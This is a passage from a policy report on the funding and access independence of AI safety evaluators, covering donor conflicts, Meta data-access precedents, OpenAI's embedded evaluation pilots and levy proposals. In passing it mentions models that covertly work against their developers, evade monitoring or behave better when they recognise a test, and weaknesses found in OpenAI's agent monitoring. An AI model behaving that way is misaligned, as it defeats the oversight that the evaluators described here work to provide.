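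Faculty had also won one of the 11 grants from the AI Safety Fund, which pooled money from Anthropic and other sponsors. A few months later, it received money from Anthropic directly. This arrangement is not improper, but a grant is less independent when its recipient can hope for a contract from one of the sponsors.

Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, raises money from investors instead. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investment can free an evaluator from needing developers' money for a few years, but investors will eventually expect a profit, and the evaluator will need paying customers. It would be more independent if most of these were hospitals, banks and other businesses that buy AI, because they need to know when a model does not work.

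### Donors whose wealth follows AI shares

Evaluators who refuse developers' money may still depend on it indirectly. A donor who owns shares in an AI company can give more when the company's value rises, and some of the research the donor funds could lower that value. The company has no part in the grant and may not know about it, but the researchers' future budget still depends partly on the success of the company they study.

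Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, is the main example. It has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, one of whose employees took part in the review of OpenAI. It has also given large sums to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, including $22.7 million in October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Funders*). Most of Coefficient's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were also early backers of Anthropic.

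The amounts could soon become much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell their shares on the stock market. This figure is a model's projection, not pledged money, and only part of it would go to AI safety. But even 1 percent of the $40 billion would be $400 million a year, many times the budget of any independent evaluator.

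Evaluators' work could affect whether those listings succeed. Both companies have recently stressed how dangerous advanced AI is and how careful they are with it, which may make them more attractive to investors, according to experts interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026). A favourable report from a respected evaluator would support their claim to be careful, while an unfavourable one might delay a listing. Galetti (2026) writes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that on 8 September OpenAI postponed its listing because of safety concerns, chiefly the Hugging Face hack, but this is an opinion column and weak evidence for such an important event. If the column is right, the hack, which METR and Redwood investigated, also delayed money that might have paid for more investigations.

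#### The case against METR

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic and METR of a conflict of interest in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, both organisations support METR, which then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos reported the allegations in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking whether they were true.

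Parts of the story are well founded. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. It valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8 percent of the company. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026, 0.8 percent would be worth about $7.7 billion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and later left it, is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

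Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient itself. Outsiders cannot easily check where the shares are. Good Ventures' latest tax filing, which reports assets of $10.1 billion, lists hundreds of public companies by name but groups its private investments into general categories.

The link to METR is the weakest part of the accusation. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on METR's published list of supporters, although the list ends with "many others". A better example on the list is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, on whose recommendation METR receives money. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. METR also found vulnerabilities at Anthropic, which counts against the claim that its reviews are suspiciously kind.

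#### How strong the incentive is

A donor who has given shares to a foundation cannot keep any profit from them. Moskovitz therefore gains nothing personally if a favourable review raises the value of Anthropic's shares, whereas an ordinary shareholder would. Coefficient, under its former name, was also funding AI safety research before Anthropic existed, so it did not take up the subject to protect an investment.

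The foundation's budget does depend on the share price, however, and a rough calculation shows by how much:

change in yearly grants = value of AI shares × change in price × payout rate

Suppose a foundation has $7.7 billion in AI shares and $10 billion in other assets, and gives away 5 percent of the total each year, or $885 million. If a damaging report lowered the share price by 1 percent, yearly grants would fall by less than $4 million, spread over everything the foundation supports. No sensible programme officer would suppress a study to avoid a loss that small. If the share price halved, yearly grants would fall by more than $190 million, or 22 percent. One report is unlikely to halve the price, but strict regulation or a long pause in development might, and evaluators' findings can contribute to either.

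The incentive is therefore weak for a single study and stronger for the overall direction of research. A donor in this position might sincerely prefer work that makes AI companies safer to work that argues for stopping them. Grantees may also guess at such a preference and adapt their proposals to it, even if the donor never expressed it. Redwood's part in the review of OpenAI provides little evidence about this, because Moskovitz's known stake is in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which may benefit from bad news about OpenAI.

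METR's ban on donations from frontier companies' employees addresses only part of the problem because, as METR describes it, the rule would still allow donations from a founder who had left the company or a foundation that already owned its shares. If Berger's projection is right, a growing share of the money available for AI safety will come from such donors, and an evaluator that refused all of it would have few other sources of funding.

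Foundations are in a better position to reduce the dependence. They could publish their holdings in AI companies and give evaluators several years' funding in advance, so that a fall in the share price could not affect work already under way. They could also sell the shares and invest in something unrelated to AI, which is difficult while the companies are private but would be easy after a stock market listing. A foundation that sold soon after a listing would no longer gain from the company's success, but a donor who expects AI to transform the economy may find it hard to give up any later rise in the price.

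## Access to models and data as a second form of dependence

An evaluator that takes no AI money still needs developers' permission to study much of what matters. METR refuses payment from developers, but it could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let METR's staff see the records. Air pollution researchers can collect data more easily. The Six Cities team set up its own instruments, and no carmaker could stop it from sampling the air.

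Anyone can buy access to a public chatbot and question it, but researchers need far more to find out whether a training method teaches models to deceive, or whether a company's agents can evade its monitoring. They may need the numbers that make up the model (its weights), versions the company has not released, logs of what its agents did, or enough computing power to repeat part of the training. A developer that controls these things can limit research even if it has no say over funding, projects or researchers. Two projects with Facebook show how this happens.

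### Social Science One

In April 2018 Facebook was under pressure because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford proposed a way for academics to study the platform without taking its money. Under their scheme, Social Science One, Facebook had only to supply the data, and charitable foundations paid for the research. A commission of academics chose the topics, the Social Science Research Council ran the peer review, and researchers could publish without Facebook's approval.

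King and Persily had expected this to take about two months, but it took 20. Social Science One named its first grantees in April 2019, long before they had the data. In August the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver it, and they began to wind down their support when Facebook missed the deadline. Facebook released the main dataset, covering about 38 million web links, in February 2020. It had added random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy, which made small groups and rarely shared links hard to study. Some of the delay was reasonable, since careless sharing with an academic had caused the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

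In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data were also wrong, because they left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with figures in a separate Facebook report. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, and there is no evidence that it acted deliberately. But researchers had no direct way to check the data against the platform, and they might never have found the error if Facebook had not published the other report.

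### The 2020 election studies

For its next large project, Facebook, now Meta, worked with academics directly. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team that studied how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during the 2020 election. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time. The team registered its plans in advance, and the lead academics had final control over the content of the papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, but its own staff handled the raw data.

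The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed instead of Meta's algorithmic one. Over three months, this changed what those users saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who observed the project as its outside rapporteur, wrote in *Science* the same month that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But he described them as having "independence by permission" and did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. The academics did not know enough about Meta's systems to know what to ask for, and Meta had little reason to tell them. Wagner wanted future researchers to have their own funding, examine the raw data and code themselves, and be less bound by the company's view of which papers should come first.

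A dispute over the feed experiment later supported his point. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues wrote in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The experiment had therefore compared the new feed with an unusual version of the old one. Its results may be correct for those weeks, but they are a poor guide to the algorithm in normal times. An AI developer could similarly change a model or its safeguards while outsiders were studying them.

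### What outsiders could see by mid-2026

Most outside researchers use the same paid services as other customers. They can read a model's answers but cannot look inside it, and the developer may alter or withdraw the model before they finish their research.

A few evaluators get more access. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

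Even early access may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave better. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack is a strong example in the argument's favour.

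CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a closer arrangement that METR and Redwood Research tried at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found in its monitoring, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

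More public money does not remove this dependence. Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, but its relationships with developers are voluntary and its staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a column in Mint.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge with "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Faculty in September, and OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

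| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring is to follow |
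| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that these terms give it less access than an employee has. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. A company has good reason to screen people who will handle its secrets, but the same power would let it exclude a critic.

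The limits on publication are more serious. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that the company had ignored a warning, but OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo had no other evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

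Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing anything it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds that one is dangerous. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it. Nine of the ten oil company contracts that Washburn examined at least affirmed the right to publish.

In other ways the agreements improve on those of the summer. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers will therefore at least know where access was limited. Goodfire's role looks less independent. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying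 Goodfire for over $5 billion.

Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to each evaluator having different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection is sound because different terms make the findings hard to compare. OpenAI has a legitimate worry that evaluators who work for several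 companies could carry its secrets to rivals.

Apollo's access may have shrunk further since then. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this is accurate, Apollo may be unable to say whether the safeguards work, even if it can publish freely.

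### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need AI company employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according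 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with evaluators (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

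Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. The effect on other employees may last longer. Even if the three did break the rules, colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong will probably say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk to evaluators by publishing what they may say and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

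### Legal rights to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that does not depend on a company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. The regulator then requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to make the change.

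A law like Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could have helped Social Science One when Facebook missed its deadlines. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under Article 40 only since October 2025, so it has little record yet. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 has gaps even for social media. Platforms still extract the data and can make the same kind of mistake Facebook did, and researchers gain no right to run experiments on the platforms.

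The article's main gap for AI safety is that it covers large platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. It might cover a chatbot's search function but not an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing access to models, because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and appoint independent experts to help. But the Commission decides what to examine, so a researcher with an awkward question would still have to persuade an official to pursue it.

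### Protection for good-faith researchers

Researchers can study some products without the company's help, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

Some companies promise not to sue researchers. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* rules out legal action over good-faith research into security flaws, but requires researchers to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. These terms are sensible for a software bug that criminals could exploit before the company fixes it, but they suit other safety research less well because the company wrote them and controls the timing. A law could extend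 the protection to tests for deception or bias, forbid retaliatory account bans and let researchers publish after a fixed period.

Such a law would protect people who test products from outside, but it would not give them inside access. Employees need separate protection. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can address those dangers. It does not protect staff who report them to a private evaluator such as METR.

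### Public computing and open-weight models

Universities can do more without a developer's help if governments give them computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 specialised chips. Researchers can use a machine like this to train models of moderate size and study their inner workings. However, the largest developers have clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and public computing does not give researchers access to the weights of private models.

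Researchers who study open-weight models do not depend on the developer for continued access. Anyone can download the weights, examine the model's internals and retrain it, and the developer cannot take back copies that people already have. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure code began to give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They saw this in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could retrain only through the company's paid service, and in an open model from Alibaba. Other researchers then reproduced the effect in small open models and examined their internals to look for the cause.

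Researchers cannot tell from weights alone how a developer trained a model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and intermediate versions along with its weights, but its models are much less capable than the leading private ones, so they may not show dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. Developers also have a safety reason to keep their strongest models closed, because users can strip the safeguards from weights they have downloaded. METR needed OpenAI's logs to learn what the company's agents wrote to one another during the Hugging Face attack, and open weights would not have given it that information.

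## Proposals for an AI levy, assessment fund or joint institute, with numbers

AI developers control the money and much of the access that safety researchers need, but the published proposals deal mainly with the money. Two describe an institution in some detail, one a fund to pay third-party evaluators and the other an endowed institute to study AI policy. Politicians and companies have also proposed taxes on AI, though nearly always for purposes other than safety research.

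### A fund that pays the evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (data centres, chips and other lasting assets). When they published the plan in July 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their auditors.

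The fund would also decide who qualified as an evaluator and which methods they could use. Evaluators would have to rotate between companies after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. These rules address most of the problems with developers hiring their own evaluators, but the plan is vaguer about access, which must be "sufficient".

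The plan's main weakness is that companies would contribute voluntarily. The payment resembles a levy because it is a fixed percentage, but a company could still leave after a bad result, and Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would punish it. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund, and they cite the Meridian Institute's management of that fund as a precedent, although Meridian was already closing by then.

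Their historical model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The owners had good reason to want honest inspections because an explosion could destroy their own property, whereas an AI developer might bear only a small part of the harm its model caused. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also want stronger liability laws, which would make developers pay for more of that harm.

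### An endowed institute for AI policy

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) proposes a body that would be more independent but have a narrower subject. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to give a new research institute an irrevocable endowment of $250 million. That is about 0.026 percent of investors' valuation of Anthropic alone in May 2026.

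The institute would spend about $12 million a year, or 4.8 percent of its capital. Of this, $3 million would pay ten senior scholars and four junior ones, and $1.5 million would bring in 20 to 30 visitors a year. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to take their money back. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

Wallsten would model the institute on the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation whose scholars helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence. He argues that AI policy scholars do not need access to private models, just as RAND's scholars did not need enriched uranium. The institute would not depend on developers' goodwill, but only because it would leave out the questions that require their help. It could compare companies' published safety policies with their public conduct, but it could not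 have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood discovered from inside the company.

He says the founders should revise or abandon the institute's design if its research has not informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years. An irrevocable endowment would make this hard to do, because the donors could not close the institute and its trustees might not want to. The founding documents would need to name an outside reviewer and specify where the remaining money should go.

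Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for copying the Health Effects Institute in AI or social media. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe the same problem but want journals to require independent ethical review of companies' experiments and fuller disclosure of past funding and special access. They do not advocate "an absolute firewall" between industry and academia, because joint projects give researchers data they could not otherwise get. Readers could then judge studies more carefully, but companies would still decide which researchers to work with.

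### AI taxes with other purposes

Most proposed AI taxes are meant to help workers or share wealth. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes, which are surcharges on the use of AI models (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, suggests a 10 percent surcharge that would go into a protected fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. He says his company, DuckDuckGo, would be willing to pay it.

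Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts. The shares would go into a public fund that makes payments to Americans, according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on their data centres' energy use and invest the proceeds in workers. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would charge large AI companies to fund job programmes and infrastructure, according to Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*.

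Developers have supported some of these aims. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for taxes on "relevant companies" to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company also announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. This is a large sum for research, but Anthropic chose the amount and the subject.

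Some proposals for taxing AI list safety research as a possible use of the revenue. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* mentions it alongside electricity grids, worker training and mental health. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue more directly that tax policy could make AI safer, and call current investment in safety "anemic". But none of the senators' plans appears to reserve a fixed share for safety research. Such a share could be very small. For example, 1 percent of the revenue from Weinberg's proposed 10 percent surcharge would equal a research levy of 0.1 percent on the same sales.

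Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* instead proposes a 25 percent tax credit for companies' spending on AI safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with any necessary redactions, and maintain a public safety policy. A company with $100 million of qualifying research could get $25 million back from taxpayers. The credit might well increase the amount of research, but the company would still choose the questions and employ the researchers. The publication rule is useful, though a company could keep a study secret by not claiming the credit for it.

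### New York's fee on developers

At least one enacted law will charge frontier developers a fee. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

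A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement. The state can recover unpaid fees and charge $1,000 a day for failing to file, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The fine for not filing is at most $365,000 a year, so the ban would matter much more to a large company. California's similar law has no such filing requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

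The fee pays for a new office that will monitor compliance and receive reports of serious incidents. It does not pay for research, but legislators could add research to the costs it covers. The office will be part of the state's financial regulator, which already funds all its work by charging the firms it regulates. New York Department of Financial Services figures show that some of this revenue also goes to other state programmes, including firefighter training and vaccinations for children. This is a helpful precedent for spending a regulatory fee on research, but a legislature could redirect research money just as easily unless the law fixed its share.

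A state fee, however, might not survive a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a light national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's law a prime target. A federal levy would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to be willing to pass it.

### How much a levy would raise

Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion at the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. The two figures total about $135 billion. Both project recent sales over a full year and neither is audited, so the results below are rough.

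*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' planned capital spending. At the assessment fund's rate of 0.05 percent, they would pay an average of $91 million each. That estimate is probably too high, because the rate is meant to cover only spending on general-purpose AI, and these companies also build data centres for other business.

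| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $135 million a year |
| 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $1.35 billion a year |
| 0.05% of the four companies' planned capital spending | $363 million for 2026 |
| Wallsten's proposed institute | $12 million a year |
| Alignment Project | about $36 million in total |
| AI Safety Fund | just over $10 million in total |

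Each year, even the 0.1 percent levy would raise more than 13 times the AI Safety Fund's total. It is unclear whether researchers could spend that much well. Britain's Alignment Project paid an average of about £450,000 per grant, so funding all 101 of its shortlisted proposals would have cost about $61 million, and funding all 800 or so applications about $480 million. A 1 percent levy would therefore be far too large for the present field, unless most of it went on computing power.

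A levy's base year also matters much more in AI than in gambling. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives an ARR figure less than a third of the latest one. At 0.1 percent, OpenAI would owe $20 million on the older figure and $70 million on the newer one.

### Why balanced funding would stay small

A joint institute with equal funding can grow only as fast as its poorer partner. The formula is

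largest balanced budget = 2 × the smaller partner's contribution

Companies could pay more than the government does at the Health Effects Institute, but that would upset the balance between industry and government funding. The gap between what companies could pay and what the government pays is much wider in AI. Mint reports that the American government's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets only $10 million a year. AISI's budget is about £66 million (roughly $88 million).

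| Government partner | Share of its budget paid in | Government pays | Largest balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | $10 million | $20 million |
| United States | One fifth | $2 million | $4 million |
| Britain | All | $88 million | $177 million |
| Britain | One fifth | $18 million | $35 million |

Neither agency could contribute its whole budget, because each has its own work to do. If the American agency paid in a fifth of its budget, a balanced institute could accept only $2 million of the $135 million that a 0.1 percent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise. Britain is a more realistic partner, and several governments could contribute together, as Britain, Canada and Australia already do in the Alignment Project. Money from foundations could count towards the public half only if they did not own AI shares.

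### Choosing what to charge

A levy could be based on a company's revenue, its capital spending or the computing power it uses to train models, and companies could easily avoid each of these in a different way. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that politicians who want AI companies to pay have often not specified the amount or the method.

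| Base | How companies could avoid it | Volatility | Foreign developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Bundle AI with other products | Moderate | Covers those that sell in the country | Covers paid services but misses free downloads |
| Capital spending | Rent computing power or build abroad | High | Misses those that build elsewhere | Covers those that build in the country |
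| Training compute | Train abroad or stay below the threshold | High, because a few large runs dominate | Hard to measure in foreign data centres | Covers free models, if training takes place in the country |

Capital spending is the worst of the three. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the charge would fall mainly on the cloud companies that own the data centres. Those companies might pass it on through higher prices, but then customers whose work had nothing to do with frontier models would also pay. Capital spending also changes sharply. The four companies' plans for 2026 were 77 percent higher than their spending the year before, and a slump could cut the research budget just as fast.

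A charge on training compute is closer to the source of the danger than a charge on revenue, and it can reach a developer who gives a model away. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover. A company might also stay under it by training several smaller models and combining them. New York closes one loophole by counting later training of an existing model towards its threshold, and Sanders's bill would let the Commerce Secretary adjust its threshold every year. An inspector would still need to verify calculations inside a private data centre, whereas companies already have to keep accounts of their sales.

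For these reasons, the best base for the levy is revenue from AI sold within the country. A Chinese or European developer would pay on its sales there, wherever it had trained the model. Bundling makes this revenue hard to measure. If Google includes an AI model in a subscription that also covers email and storage, the subscription price doesn't show how much is for AI. Sanders's bill would force companies to separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days, which is more drastic than calculating a small levy requires. It would be simpler to count the tokens that customers use through the subscription and value them at the price the company charges outside developers.

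Training compute is still useful for deciding who pays. The law could cover companies that meet New York's thresholds for computing power and total revenue, and charge them according to their AI sales. Start-ups would pay nothing. Cloud companies that charge customers to run open-weight models could pay on that revenue too. People who run a free model on their own machines would not pay the levy, but researchers can study those models without asking permission.

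The best answer to volatility is to fix the research budget and divide it among the companies, as New Zealand does with its gambling levy. For a budget of $100 million,

company's payment = $100 million × its AI sales in the country ÷ all covered companies' AI sales in the country

An American levy that raised $100 million for researchers would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about 0.15 percent of their American sales if those sales made up half of their combined revenue and no other company paid. OpenAI would owe about $52 million and Anthropic about $48 million if American customers provided the same share of each company's revenue. Both would owe less if Google, Microsoft and other companies also paid. If sales halved, the rate would double to raise the same amount.

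### Two designs

The first design is a joint institute based in Britain with a budget of $40 million a year. Governments would pay half, about £15 million. If Britain paid all of that half, it would equal a little under a quarter of AISI's budget. The second design is an American body with $100 million a year from the levy described above. Both should be freestanding. Wallsten points out that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, despite generous support from outside donors, because it did not fit the university's way of running departments.

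| Point of influence | Joint institute | Levy-funded body |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of payment | Governments and developers each put five years' money ($100 million) in escrow at the start | The law fixes the budget, raises it with inflation and lets the body keep unspent money |
| Governance | Each side may reject two board candidates and must publish its reasons | National scientific academies and consumer groups appoint the board for fixed terms |
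| Agenda | Sponsors may suggest topics; the institute's scientists decide and reserve a quarter of the budget for topics no sponsor suggested | Scientists decide after public consultation; at least a third goes to possible harms from existing products and training methods |
| Selection of grantees | Outside experts score proposals; sponsors have no score or veto | Outside experts, many from abroad, score proposals; the body assigns standard tests at random |
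| Publication | Researchers may publish after 60 days; a security panel may remove dangerous details but not conclusions | The law guarantees the same right; the last payment follows publication |
| Access to models and data | Developers agree to it in the founding contract | A regulator can order it and fine companies that refuse |

The escrow account would close the main gap in the Health Effects Institute's design by preventing either partner from leaving in the middle of a research plan. Either partner could still refuse to renew after five years, so the institute should start negotiating the next term in the third year and stop making new grants if it has no replacement for a partner that won't renew.

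The limit on vetoes is a compromise, because developers will not trust a board picked by their opponents, but an unlimited veto would let them exclude all their critics. In either design, no board member could work for an AI developer or own shares in one. The British government also wants AI to succeed, so its half of the money would not fully balance the companies' half. Including governments that face the risks of AI but have no large developer of their own would help correct this.

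Publishing AI safety research needs more care than publishing research on car exhaust. A paper that explains how to make a model help with a biological weapon could do serious harm, so a panel needs to be able to remove the instructions. The institute's board should appoint the panel, because OpenAI's agreements with evaluators show the problem with letting the company decide. The panel should have to finish within the 60 days and state publicly what kind of material it removed.

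The contract should name the models, logs and internal records that researchers can access, including unreleased models. It should also require the developer to record every change to a model or its safeguards during a study, so that researchers can tell whether a result is typical. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the 2020 election studies, and the journals' reviewers did not know about them.

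The levy-funded body could get some information without asking the companies. New York's law lets the state share reports of serious incidents with other government bodies, and a federal law could give a public research body the right to receive such reports. The body would still need the power to require developers to give it access to their models, since incident reports contain only what developers have noticed and chosen to describe.

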